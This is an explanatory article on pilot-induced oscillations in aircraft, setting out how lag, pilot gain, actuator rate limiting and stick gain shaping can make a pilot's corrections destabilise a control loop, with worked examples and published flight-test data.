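# Pilot-induced oscillation and how delayed human correction can destabilise a system

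## What a pilot-induced oscillation is

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is a sustained or growing swing of an aircraft caused by the pilot's efforts to control it. The pilot sees an error, such as a nose that has risen too high, and corrects it. The correction takes effect too late and too strongly, so it produces an error in the opposite direction, which the pilot also corrects. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, traces the problem to the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903, which was barely controllable in pitch. It has since occurred in fighters, airliners, helicopters and the Space Shuttle. Other people who correct a process after seeing its results can fall into the same pattern if their corrections are too large and take effect slowly.

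One of the most closely studied cases took place on 26 January 1960, in an early version of the T-38, a US jet trainer. The flight record, which appears in the US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), begins with a small, rapid pitching motion while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The automatic stabiliser, which is supposed to damp out pitching, had become unstable and was causing the motion. The pilot switched it off and tried to counter the upset that followed. An oscillation of 1.2 hertz (cycles per second) developed almost at once. It reached ±5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity in each direction) within about one cycle, then grew more gradually to ±8 g, dangerously near the aircraft's design limits. It ended when the pilot stopped trying to control the aircraft.

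### Why a late correction feeds the error

A controller uses feedback when it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. After taking over, the T-38 pilot moved the stick in response to the aircraft's pitching, and each movement changed the pitching. Engineers call this a closed loop and say that the pilot is "in the loop". In an open loop, the pilot moves the stick without regard to what the aircraft is doing at that moment, as when a test pilot deliberately pumps the stick back and forth to feel how the aircraft responds. The resulting swing is not a PIO, and on Klyde's account neither is a swing that continues when the pilot is no longer trying to control the aircraft. The T-38 flight therefore contained two oscillations, and only the one that began after the pilot took over was a PIO.

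The loop's gain is the amount of correction it produces for a given error. It depends on both the pilot and the aircraft. If a pilot pushes with 10 newtons for every degree of error, and the aircraft pitches by a tenth of a degree for every newton, the total gain is one, so a one-degree error produces a one-degree correction.

The other important quantity is delay, and its effect depends on how fast the aircraft is swinging. Engineers therefore express delay as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle it takes up, with a full cycle equal to 360 degrees. At 1.2 hertz a cycle lasts 0.83 seconds, so a delay of 0.42 seconds is half a cycle, or 180 degrees. In a five-second cycle, the same delay is only 30 degrees and does little harm.

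In this invented example, the pilot's corrections take effect half a cycle late, a lag of 180 degrees. A gust lifts the nose of a stable aircraft by one degree, and the nose would settle back without any correction. The pilot pushes the nose down in proportion to the error, but by the time the push acts, the effect of the gust has gone, so the push creates a new nose-down error. The pilot pulls up to correct that error, and the pull is also half a cycle late. The table gives the size of each swing in degrees, nose-up positive, for three values of the total gain.

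| Swing | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1.0 | Gain 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the gust) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| 3 | +0.64 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −1.00 | −1.95 |
| 5 | +0.41 | +1.00 | +2.44 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −3.05 |

At the T-38's frequency the rows would be 0.42 seconds apart, so the swings in the right-hand column would triple in about two seconds. A real aircraft moves smoothly rather than in steps, but the same boundary applies. If the total gain is one at the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees, the oscillation does not die away. The table also shows why letting go of the controls can stop the oscillation. Letting go cuts the pilot's gain to zero, so a stable aircraft settles after the last correction takes effect.

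Each of these corrections looks right to the pilot, who pulls when the nose is low and pushes when it is high, but by the time the aircraft responds to each pull, the nose is already up. Under Klyde's definition, a PIO occurs when the aircraft oscillates, some measure of its motion (attitude, rate of rotation or acceleration) is about 180 degrees out of phase with the pilot's control input, and the swings are large enough for the pilot to notice and to impair the task. Klyde's examples include the records of an F-14 fighter attempting to refuel in flight in 1990 and an MV-22 tiltrotor near a ship in 1999. In both, the attitude was about 180 degrees out of phase with the stick when the oscillation started, and further out of phase by the end.

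In a fully developed oscillation, the delay may not come mostly from the pilot's reaction time. Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995) explain in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* that a pilot who recognises a regular swing can reproduce it with no lag, up to about 3 hertz. All 180 degrees of lag then come from the aircraft, so quicker reflexes would not help. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the second chapter of the National Research Council's study, gives the typical frequency of such oscillations as 0.6 to 1.5 hertz for an aircraft that behaves as a rigid body, a range that includes the T-38's 1.2 hertz.

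"The machine" here includes the airframe, the control linkage, the motors that move the control surfaces, and any computers or stabilisers in between. The pilot feels their combined behaviour, and engineers call the combination the effective aircraft. It can change in an instant while the airframe stays the same. When the T-38 pilot switched off the stabiliser, the pilot was suddenly controlling a different effective aircraft. The linkage also contained a bobweight, an unbalanced mass that lets the pilot feel the aircraft's acceleration through the stick. According to Klyde, McRuer and Myers, the aircraft behaved differently for small and large stick movements, depending on whether the bobweight was having an effect.

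Pilots take time to adapt to such changes. They can keep using the control technique that suited the old effective aircraft for anywhere from one or two reaction times to many seconds. The T-38's oscillation reached ±5 g in about a second, so most of the growth could have happened before any pilot had adapted.

### The three conditions

Severe oscillations are rare because they require several conditions at once. The National Research Council's committee named three: a pilot controlling tightly, poor effective aircraft dynamics, and a trigger.

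Tight control means high pilot gain, with full attention on small errors. Most flying does not require it. A skilled pilot usually makes a practised movement, waits for the result and adjusts if necessary. Aerial refuelling and landing require continuous, precise correction, and many of the reported events happened during these tasks. But pilots complete them every day without trouble, so tight control cannot be the whole explanation.

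Poor dynamics usually means too much lag or the wrong aircraft gain. Lag accumulates from many small sources, including filters, digital processing, the control linkage and the motors that move the control surfaces. Lag narrows the range of gains that a pilot can safely use. Too little aircraft gain makes the aircraft sluggish, and too much makes it oversensitive, which the committee considered the more important fault.

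A trigger is an event or change that starts an oscillation in a susceptible loop. For the T-38, it was the failed stabiliser and the jolt of disconnecting it. In 1993, an MD-11 airliner began to oscillate after its slats, movable surfaces on the front of the wing, deployed by accident. Gusts can also act as triggers, as can a change in the pilot's attention or aims.

This last condition is the loosest of the three. The committee held that these events require a trigger, but it defined a trigger broadly, as a mismatch between the pilot's way of controlling and the aircraft, so an investigator who already knows that an oscillation happened will nearly always find something that fits. Pilots can also bring on some oscillations deliberately, just by correcting harder, in which case the only trigger is the rise in gain. Triggers are so varied that many flying-qualities researchers doubt anyone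 could remove them all. Klyde, McRuer and Myers share the doubt but still think it worth removing those that designers can find.

### Harmless and severe oscillations

Almost every pilot has caused a small oscillation while getting used to an aircraft. Tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960 produced 15 such incidents, 7 of them with pilots flying the type for the first time. Releasing the stick stops the oscillation, and practice keeps it from recurring. A "bobble" is an even milder oscillation, a brief, small swing that follows a moment of excessive pilot gain and dies away. Klyde would also exclude the ballooning of a student pilot's first landings, in which the aircraft floats up and sinks again once or twice, from the definition of a pilot-induced oscillation.

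Even a pilot who knows the aircraft well can get into a severe oscillation. Often the pilot cannot let go of the controls because the ground or another aircraft is close, and has to keep some control while trying to recover. Many pilots become locked into the control movements that sustain the oscillation, while feeling that they have lost all connection with the aircraft. Klyde says that in an ordinary handling problem the pilot drives the oscillation, whereas in a true PIO the oscillation drives the pilot's inputs, and the pilot has to abandon the original task to stop it. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to data, since Klyde concedes that the two can look identical on a recording and that only the pilot can tell them apart.

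Engineers also sort the events by mechanism. McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, proposed a scheme of three categories, which the National Research Council's committee adopted:

- Category I oscillations are essentially linear, meaning that the effective aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's command, and they come from excessive lag or unsuitable gain.
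- Category II oscillations occur when a control surface reaches the limit of its speed or travel, and a surface at its speed limit (rate limiting) falls behind the command and adds further lag.
- Category III oscillations involve a more complex change in the behaviour of the aircraft or the pilot, such as a switch of control mode, so that the loop before the change differs from the loop after it.

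The T-38 belongs in Category III. The categories are not ranked by severity, and a Category I oscillation can destroy an aircraft. Klyde reports that Category I is the most common in research flights but the least common in operational flying, and that Category II accounts for most severe events.

Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on two scales. The Cooper-Harper scale runs from 1 to 10 and measures how hard the pilot has to work to get acceptable performance. At 3 the effort is minimal, at 6 it is extensive, at 9 the pilot is struggling to keep control, and at 10 control is lost. The PIO tendency scale runs from 1, no tendency towards unwanted motion, to 6, at which even normal control may set off a growing oscillation. In data that Klyde, McRuer and Myers reproduce, Cooper-Harper ratings worsened by no more than one point when the aircraft's gain was up to 50 percent above or below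 the best value, because pilots adjusted their own gain to compensate. Beyond that range the ratings worsened sharply.

### The name and the question of blame

The term "pilot-induced" seems to blame the pilot, and several groups have tried to replace it. The National Research Council's committee kept the initials PIO but used them to mean "pilot-involved oscillation". For the whole family of unwanted motions it used "aircraft-pilot coupling", which does not assign blame and also covers events in which the aircraft departs from its intended path without oscillating, as in the second crash of the Swedish JAS 39 fighter, in 1993. Other writers prefer "pilot-in-the-loop" or "pilot-assisted" oscillation. Klyde, McRuer and Myers agreed that the pilot is seldom at fault but recommended keeping the old name, because pilots and engineers all knew it and the proposed replacements had only led to new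 arguments.

Investigators have reasons for listing pilot error as the cause. The effective aircraft is usually stable when its flight control system flies it alone, and the oscillation occurs only while the pilot is trying to control it. An analyst with the flight record can often work out afterwards which actions would have avoided the event. Some pilots do control the aircraft in a way that is wrong for the task, and the National Research Council's committee accepted pilot error as the proper finding in those cases.

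The committee did not accept that explanation for most severe cases. It believed that most came from design deficiencies, especially in the flight control system, which misled pilots into actions that made things worse. An analyst may need days to find the right sequence of actions, but a pilot in a 1.2-hertz oscillation has less than a second per cycle. The oscillation stops when the pilot lets go, which shows only that the pilot is a necessary part of the loop. Removing the excess lag would also stop it, and a designer can do that before anyone flies.

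Almost every aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, in which the stick sends electrical signals to computers, had at least one such event during development. The committee's list includes the F-16, the F-18, the B-2, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777. Test pilots were flying these aircraft, and it is hard to believe that so many of them were simply careless. Klyde, McRuer and Myers had reached a similar view of blame two years before the committee did, but their agreement is weaker support because the two groups were largely looking at the same evidence. The committee took most of its historical cases from McRuer's survey.

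Much less is known about PIOs in everyday service. Confirmed events are rare, which may mean that engineers had fixed the faults before the aircraft entered service. But manufacturers remove the elaborate test recorders before then, and most airline and squadron pilots have not been trained to recognise a PIO. Pilots often blame the oscillation on their own poor flying, and the committee suspected that many never report it.

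## Calculating how much delay and gain the loop can bear

Engineers can measure the aircraft's share of the loop's gain and lag. The pilot's share is harder to measure, because pilots change how they fly to suit the aircraft. Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan concluded that this adaptability made a mathematical treatment almost impossible. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote that objection in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* and largely answer it. Pilots adapt in a regular way, so pilot and aircraft together behave much the same across a wide range of aircraft.

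### The crossover model

The regularity appears near the crossover frequency, where the loop's total gain is one. In that region a single expression, the crossover model, describes the pilot (Yp) multiplied by the aircraft (Yc):

Yp · Yc ≈ (ωc / s) · e^(−τs)

- ωc is the crossover frequency in radians per second (6.28 radians per second is one cycle per second). If the pilot corrects 10 percent harder, ωc rises by 10 percent, so it measures how tightly the pilot is controlling.
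- 1/s is the mathematical sign for accumulation over time. As long as an error lasts, the response to it keeps building.
- τ is the effective time delay in seconds. It combines the pilot's delay with the many small lags in the aircraft, and the term e^(−τs) shifts the whole response later by that amount.

The aircraft's attitude changes at a rate proportional to the error τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 3.78 and τ is 0.3, a one-degree pitch error makes the nose move at 3.78 degrees per second after a delay of 0.3 seconds.

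McRuer and Krendel use recordings of a professional instructor pilot to show how people arrive at this form. The pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and watched a screen that displayed only the error. The target moved in a random-looking way, and an analogue computer simulated the vehicle, which the experimenters changed from run to run. They then slid the trace of the pilot's response along the trace of the error until the two matched, and read off the delay.

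| Effect of holding the stick over | What the pilot responded to | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves at a constant rate | The size of the error | 0.14 |
| Same, but the rate takes a moment to build | The error and, in part, its rate of change | 0.16 |
| Vehicle accelerates steadily | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 |
| Vehicle runs away faster and faster (unstable) | The size of the error | 0.07 |

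In each run, the person at the stick adapted to how the vehicle responded. When the stick commanded a rate, the vehicle accumulated the input over time, so the pilot only had to push in proportion to the error. When the stick commanded an acceleration, the vehicle accumulated the input twice, and the pilot cancelled one accumulation by responding to how fast the error was changing. In another run, the stick set the vehicle's position directly, and the subject, a relatively untrained non-pilot, accumulated the error with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

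Matching traces by eye is crude, and most of these runs came from one person. But McRuer and Krendel also collected measurements from many laboratories that used more exact methods, and the same form fits most of them near crossover. It fits poorly far above or below crossover, though this usually matters little for stability. Far below crossover, the gain is so high that the aircraft follows the command closely anyway, and far above it, the gain is too low for the feedback to have much effect.

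### What the human delay consists of

The National Research Council's committee divides a pilot's performance into perception, decision and action. The pilot senses and interprets what the aircraft is doing, chooses a response, and moves the stick. Tracking experiments measure the total time these steps take, not the time for each. McRuer and Krendel split that total into a central part, for sensing and processing, and a part for the nerves and muscles that move the stick. Experimenters observed the muscular part directly, using electrodes on the opposing muscles of the arm.

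Hess (1997), in *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, gives values for a similar division. His model pilot has a central delay of 0.2 seconds and muscles that respond like a damped spring with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second. On its own, this muscle response would add about 0.14 seconds of delay to slow movements. Hess chose these values as representative and did not measure them in a particular pilot.

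The total delay also depends on the vehicle. In the more exact measurements that McRuer and Krendel reproduce, subjects who controlled a vehicle's rate had a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds. Subjects who controlled its acceleration had a lower crossover frequency, 3.25 radians per second, and a longer delay, 0.33 seconds. The extra 0.15 seconds comes from having to anticipate. An aircraft that requires anticipation therefore slows its pilot's responses in a loop that can tolerate less delay.

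Subjects also reacted more quickly when the target moved faster. Their delay fell by about 0.08 seconds for each radian per second added to the range of frequencies in the target's motion. McRuer and Krendel believe this was mainly because the subjects tensed their muscles.

All these figures come from trained, motivated people giving the task their full attention in calm surroundings, so they are close to the best anyone should expect. To find out how much worse the figures can get, experimenters give the subject an unstable vehicle and make it diverge faster and faster until the subject loses control. The rate of divergence at that moment measures the subject's delay. Laboratories have used the test to study fatigue, alcohol, other drugs, heat and noise.

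### Where the loop becomes unstable

Suppose the aircraft is swinging steadily at a frequency ω. The loop's gain at that frequency is ωc/ω, and its lag is the sum of two parts. Accumulation contributes 90 degrees at every frequency, because the response keeps building until the error returns to zero, a quarter of a cycle after the error's peak. The delay contributes ωτ radians, which grows with frequency.

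The total reaches the critical 180 degrees when the delay contributes the other 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, so that

ω = π / (2τ)

The boundary, as in the example of the gust, is a gain of one at this frequency. The gain is one at the crossover frequency, so the limit is

ωc = π / (2τ)

Below this value disturbances die away, and above it they grow. At the limit the delay takes up a quarter of the cycle, so the oscillation has a period of four times the delay. (For the gust, the period was only twice the delay, because there the delay had to supply the whole 180 degrees.)

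A small extra delay can make a good aircraft oscillate, as an example from the National Research Council's committee shows. The total delay is 0.3 seconds, which the committee associates with excellent pilot ratings, and the aircraft contributes about 0.1 seconds of it. The limit is then π/(2 × 0.3), or 5.24 radians per second, a little under one cycle per second.

A pilot who is tracking tightly still stays below the limit. The committee takes a phase margin of about 25 degrees as typical, so the lag at the crossover frequency is 155 degrees. Accumulation accounts for 90 of those, which leaves 65 degrees, or 1.134 radians, for the delay. Dividing by the 0.3-second delay gives a crossover frequency of 3.78 radians per second. This pilot could correct 39 percent harder before reaching the limit. After a gust, the aircraft's wobble shrinks to roughly a third of its size with every cycle.

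Adding 0.12 seconds of delay brings the total to 0.42 and lowers the limit to π/(2 × 0.42), or 3.74 radians per second. The pilot is still working at 3.78, which is now just above the limit. The wobble that used to vanish within a few seconds grows instead, at first by only about 3 percent per cycle, and any increase in the pilot's gain makes it grow faster. The committee chose 0.12 seconds to represent the lag that appears when a control surface reaches its maximum speed, so the pilot in its example gets no warning of the delay.

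The same arithmetic gives the limit for other delays:

| Total delay (s) | Limit on crossover frequency (rad/s) | Crossover frequency with a 25-degree margin (rad/s) | Period of oscillation at the limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.85 | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 5.24 | 3.78 | 1.2 |
| 0.42 | 3.74 | 2.70 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.62 | 1.89 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.13 | 4.0 |

To restore the 25-degree margin after the change, the pilot would have to cut gain by 29 percent, lowering the crossover frequency from 3.78 to 2.70 radians per second. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximate rule that the average squared error is inversely proportional to the square of the crossover frequency, provided the target moves slowly by comparison. By this rule, the cut would almost double the squared error. A pilot trying to hold position behind a tanker therefore has a good reason to work near the stability limit,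 and may not know where it is.

### Two aircraft that differ in lag

Flight tests give some support to the calculation. The National Research Council's committee compared two test configurations with similar slower pitching behaviour, which had the same natural frequency of 2.41 radians per second. The configurations differed mainly in their lag at high frequencies.

| | Low-lag aircraft | High-lag aircraft |
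|---|---|---|
| Phase delay (s) | 0.054 | 0.19 |
| Neutral-stability frequency (rad/s) | 6.17 | 3.54 |
| Frequency at which the lag is 135 degrees (rad/s) | 3.03 | 2.14 |
| Cooper-Harper ratings | 2, 2, 3 | 8, 10, 8 |
| PIO tendency ratings | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

Phase delay, expressed in seconds, measures how quickly the lag grows with frequency near the point of instability. The neutral-stability frequency is the frequency at which the lag reaches 180 degrees, so it is the highest crossover frequency a pilot can use. According to the committee, the low-lag aircraft allows 1.75 times the performance of the high-lag one. Pilots rated the low-lag aircraft excellent. The high-lag aircraft went into oscillation several times during the tests, and one of its three ratings was a 10, the rating for loss of control.

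The committee also calculated the range of gain each pilot can use. Below a minimum gain, the pilot has little real control over the pitching motion. From its analysis of severe oscillations, the committee concluded that a pilot should be able to raise the gain to at least three times that minimum before the loop becomes unstable. In the high-lag aircraft the factor is only about 2.1, so a pilot who corrects firmly enough to hold the nose where it should be is already close to an oscillation.

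The committee's comparison is only an illustration, as it covers two aircraft with three ratings each, chosen for their contrast. Hess analysed 32 flight-tested configurations, whose ratings ran from excellent to uncontrollable. His model pilot had the same central delay and muscle response in all of them, and the same crossover frequency of 2 radians per second in all but two. From the model's output he could sort the configurations into the three standard bands of handling quality with one error. He had fitted the boundaries between the bands to the same ratings, so the result was not a prediction. It is also not fully independent of the committee's comparison, because two of his configurations have the same average ratings as the committee's pair and are probably the same aircraft. Still, he could account for nearly the whole spread in ratings without assuming that any pilot reacted more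 slowly than another.

### Whether slow reactions are to blame

These oscillations are often blamed on slow human reactions, which is partly right. In the worked example, the pilot accounts for about 0.2 of the original 0.3 seconds of delay, and a controller with no delay of its own could correct much harder before the loop became unstable. Any calculation of how tightly a person can control a machine has to include the person's delay.

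The explanation is much weaker as an account of why one aircraft oscillates and another does not, because pilots bring a delay of this kind to every aircraft, including those they rate 2. When the committee compared the two aircraft using a model pilot with no delay, the high-lag aircraft still reached its limit at little more than half the frequency of the other. Some of what looks like slow human reaction also comes from the machine. The instructor pilot in McRuer and Krendel's recordings took three times as long to respond when the stick commanded an acceleration as when it commanded a rate.

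Reaction time also matters less once an oscillation becomes regular, because the pilot can predict the error instead of waiting to see it. The crossover model describes compensatory control, in which the pilot sees an error and responds after a delay. McRuer and Krendel recommend random-looking targets for experiments on compensatory control because subjects who notice a pattern start to use it.

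A steady oscillation is such a pattern. Engineers call the pilot's nearly lag-free response to it synchronous control, in which the pilot pulls hardest when the nose is lowest. The National Research Council's committee regards synchronous control as the most common example of "precognitive" control, in which the pilot makes a practised movement without continuously checking the result.

Pursuit control falls between the two. The pilot can see both where the aircraft should be and where it is, and can respond to a movement of the target before it turns into an error. If the pilot has to drop back to compensatory control, perhaps because the target has disappeared from view, the delay suddenly increases. The committee lists such switches among the possible triggers of an oscillation in an aircraft that is already susceptible.

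### Why an established oscillation persists

According to the National Research Council's committee, a pilot-induced oscillation that involves no rate limiting or change of mode begins under compensatory control and may become synchronous as it develops. Synchronous control takes the pilot's delay out of the loop, which by itself should steady it. In the worked example, the aircraft contributes about 0.22 of the 0.42 seconds of delay after the change. Without the pilot's 0.2 seconds, the limit would rise from 3.74 to about 7.1 radians per second, and a pilot who kept the same gain would be well below it.

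An oscillation continues only if the gain is high enough, but at that gain good timing does not stop it, because the aircraft can supply all 180 degrees of lag by itself. The high-lag test aircraft does so at 3.54 radians per second, or one swing every 1.8 seconds. To stop the oscillation, the pilot has to reduce the gain or act well ahead of the swing, pushing while the nose is still low.

Flight records fit the synchronous model well. The National Research Council's committee notes that in many oscillations the stick moves almost exactly in time with the aircraft, and it calls the model the most valuable one for understanding a fully developed oscillation. The model reduces the pilot to a single number, the gain. According to Gibson, an engineer the committee quotes, the peaks of the pilot's input line up with the peaks of the pitch attitude when the stick is conventional, as the model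 requires. With a stick that has very little travel, the pilot tends to bang it from one side to the other, and the input lines up with the rate of pitching instead. The assumption that the pilot responds without lag is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends partly on the stick.

A more serious weakness is that the synchronous model does not explain why the pilot's gain is so high. Analysts choose the gain that puts the loop on the verge of instability, then find the oscillation frequency from the aircraft's lag. This gives a good estimate of how fast a susceptible aircraft will oscillate if a pilot raises the gain that far, but it cannot predict whether a given pilot will do so.

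The high gain has several plausible explanations. The task may not allow the pilot to relax. Gibson remarked that extreme attitude changes close to the ground would be stupefying, and that nobody could expect a subtle control strategy in such conditions. The aircraft's lag may also have increased, which would lower the limit to the gain the pilot was already using. Hess hypothesised that the pilot switches from tracking the error to tracking its rate of change, and that this switch starts and sustains the oscillation. He noted that researchers had reached little consensus about how pilots start and sustain these events.

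The committee considers existing models adequate for fully developed oscillations but unsuitable for the transients in which a pilot changes from one way of controlling to another. McRuer's survey lists such transitions, in the pilot or the aircraft, among the main sources of severe oscillations. The limit ωc = π/(2τ) is therefore most reliable for a pilot who is tracking steadily. It shows how much extra gain or delay would destabilise the loop, but is less informative about what happens in the few seconds afterwards.

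### Measuring a pilot's dynamics

The formula requires the delay and the crossover frequency, which are easy to measure wrongly. Dividing the pilot's stick movements by the error the pilot saw can give the wrong answer, because in a closed loop the stick movements also cause the error. McRuer and Krendel warn that if the pilot's own random movements are large compared with the effects of the target, this calculation yields the negative inverse of the aircraft's dynamics instead of the pilot's dynamics. They prefer to use a target made up of many sine waves at known frequencies. The pilot's output at those frequencies is a response to the target, and most of the rest is noise that the pilot has added.

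That remedy requires a laboratory, or at least a display that the experimenter controls. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, used ordinary manoeuvres in a flight simulator instead. A pilot flew a simulated quadcopter from a hover to a marker 10 or 20 metres away and stopped it there, three times for each distance. Bonner and Kirchner then searched for one set of six numbers that described the pilot in all six runs. They judged each candidate set by whether it reproduced the quadcopter's motion, rather than the stick movements, because a model fitted to the stick movements alone can fail to bring the vehicle to its goal, as happened in an example they give.

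The model follows the recorded flights well, but Bonner and Kirchner fitted it to those same flights, and all six were versions of one short manoeuvre. It can stand in for the pilot in a simulation of that task, but it has no separate term for delay, so it does not directly give a value of τ for the stability limit.

Both methods describe the pilot by a single set of numbers for the whole recording, which is a drawback if the pilot changes from compensatory to synchronous control partway through. Klyde avoids this by using wavelets, which track how the frequencies in a signal change over time. At each instant, his method finds the frequency at which the pilot's input is strongest and the aircraft's lag at that frequency. Strong input together with a large lag indicates an oscillation. Klyde tried the method on 26 cases from flight tests with three pilots, and its results matched the pilots'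 own PIO ratings in 23 of them. He concluded that the method had worked as intended in the other three too, but only after seeing the results, so 23 out of 26 is the safer figure. The method does not separate out the pilot's delay, but it can show when the aircraft's lag at the pilot's working frequency is approaching 180 degrees.

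## Finding what makes a stable loop fail suddenly

The limit ωc = π/(2τ) assumes that the aircraft responds in the same proportion to large and small commands. Many aircraft do not, so a pilot's large corrections can be unstable even when small ones are stable. Test pilots have long reported aircraft that handled well until moments before a violent oscillation, and they call such a sudden change a flying-qualities "cliff". *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* identifies two common causes in the flight control system. A control surface may reach its top speed, or the aircraft's gain may rise as the stick moves further from the centre.

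### How a surface falls behind its command

An actuator, the motor that moves a control surface, has a top speed. Suppose the pilot moves the stick back and forth smoothly, so that the commanded surface angle is a sine wave. The command changes fastest as it passes through the middle of its swing. If its amplitude is A degrees and its frequency is ω radians per second, its speed there is A × ω degrees per second. Rate limiting begins when that speed equals the surface's top speed V:

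A · ω = V

A surface with a top speed of 40 degrees per second can therefore follow a swing of up to 8 degrees at 5 radians per second. In *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I*, Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995) simulated this surface at that frequency with commands of three sizes. The delay for the largest command comes from *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, in which Klyde and Mitchell used the same actuator settings.

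| Command amplitude (degrees) | Peak speed commanded (degrees/s) | Surface movement | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Smooth | 0.05 |
| 9 | 45 | Almost smooth | About 0.05 |
| 15 | 75 | Triangular | 0.15 |

With the 9-degree command, the surface moves at its top speed only briefly in each swing and soon catches up, but with the 15-degree command it moves at top speed nearly all the time. When the larger command peaks and starts to fall, the surface is still rising towards it, and it reverses only when the two meet. The surface then falls behind again on the way down, so its position traces a triangular wave that is smaller and later than the command. Increasing the command by two-thirds has tripled the delay.

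The size of the lag follows from the shape of the triangle. The surface takes a quarter of a cycle, or π/(2ω) seconds, to travel from the centre to its peak at speed V, so the peak is πV/(2ω). The command has the same value at that moment, having fallen from its own peak, which gives

cos(lag) = πV / (2Aω)

This formula holds once the surface is always moving at top speed. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) puts this fully developed condition at 1.862 times the onset frequency or, for a fixed frequency, 1.862 times the onset amplitude. At this ratio, which equals √(1 + π²/4), the command moves away just after meeting the surface as fast as the surface can follow.

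The next table shows how a rate limit affects a surface with no other lag. The second column is the lag the limit adds, and the third is the fraction of the original gain that remains.

| Peak commanded speed ÷ top speed | Added lag (degrees) | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 0.88 |
| 1.7 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 1.862 | 32.5 | 0.68 |
| 3.0 | 58 | 0.42 |

The limit has no effect below onset, so a pilot making small corrections cannot discover it. In some older aircraft, the pilot could feel it. The stick worked a hydraulic valve that hit a mechanical stop when the surface fell behind, typically by about 2 degrees, and the stick then became harder to move. The stop also kept the stick from getting far ahead of the surface. Later mechanical systems gave the valve more travel, and fly-by-wire removed the physical connection. Unless designers add an artificial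 cue, the pilot can now command far more than the surface can deliver and notice only that the aircraft is responding strangely.

### How little extra input it takes

The National Research Council's committee estimated how close a good pilot in a good aircraft might be to this condition. Its example is the tightly controlled loop from the previous section, which has a total delay of 0.3 seconds and a phase margin of 25 degrees, with commands already near the onset of rate limiting. The committee wrote that 10 to 20 percent more pilot input can use up the whole margin.

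The committee gave the frequency of the resulting oscillation as about 3.5 radians per second, which is slightly too low. Adding lag equal to the 25-degree phase margin makes the loop oscillate at the pilot's crossover frequency, which is 3.78 radians per second in this example. The error hardly affects the committee's figure of 0.12 seconds for the equivalent extra delay, since 25 degrees at 3.78 radians per second is 0.115 seconds. This extra delay is enough to take the aircraft's share of the delay past the 0.19 seconds of the high-lag test aircraft.

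The estimate of 10 to 20 percent needs more explanation, because the limit adds only 4 degrees of lag when a pilot starting exactly at onset makes the commands 20 percent larger. Adding 25 degrees requires commands 70 percent larger. The committee's example also counts the lag but leaves out the loss of gain, which steadies the loop. In *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the committee says that this kind of sudden failure requires a phase margin below 20 degrees, but its worked example uses 25.

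The crossover model, the simple description of pilot and aircraft in the previous section, supports the lower figure. With a fully developed rate limit in the loop, an oscillation can sustain itself only if ωc · τ is greater than π²/8, or 1.23 radians, which means a phase margin below about 19 degrees. A pilot with a 25-degree margin is outside this range, but 9 percent more gain is enough to enter it.

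The committee's estimate is therefore plausible if the 10 to 20 percent is a rise in the pilot's gain and something also disturbs the aircraft. With 20 percent more gain, the example pilot still has a 12-degree margin, and small swings die away. But the swing grows if a disturbance makes the pilot command the control surface to move at more than about 2.3 times its top speed. None of these figures comes from a flight measurement, and a real aircraft will have a different threshold.

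Jump resonance is a sudden change from a small response to a large one, caused by a slight increase in the input. In a rate-limited loop, a larger command produces more lag, and more lag can produce a larger swing, which calls for a larger command. In *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017) simulated the X-15, an American rocket plane, with a mathematical model of the pilot and a control surface limited to 15 degrees per second. With the same aircraft and pilot gain, the simulated plane settled after a small disturbance but went into a steady oscillation after a large one.

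They call the large oscillation "hidden" because an engineer who tests for instability with small disturbances will never find it. The simulated pilot's gain never changed, so returning to the gain that had worked before would not end the oscillation. The result depends on the values they chose for the pilot, so it shows that the two outcomes can coexist but not how often they do in flight.

### Gain that rises with stick movement

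A loop can also fail suddenly without added lag. Almost all fly-by-wire aircraft use gain shaping, in which each degree of stick movement has a small effect near the centre and a larger one further out. This gives the pilot fine control for small corrections while still allowing the control surface's full travel at full stick.

Suppose the aircraft's gain triples once the stick moves beyond a breakpoint, a. The National Research Council's committee calls a slope ratio of 3 typical and moderate. It also takes 1.5 as a typical gain margin for a pilot who is tracking tightly, which means that the loop can stand 50 percent more gain before it becomes unstable. For a stick movement of amplitude A, larger than a, the command at the peak is a + 3(A − a), in units where the inner slope is one. The gain at the peak is that command divided by the stick movement:

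gain = 3 − 2a/A

Setting this equal to 1.5 gives A = 4a/3.

| Stick movement (multiples of a) | Command at the peak | Gain relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

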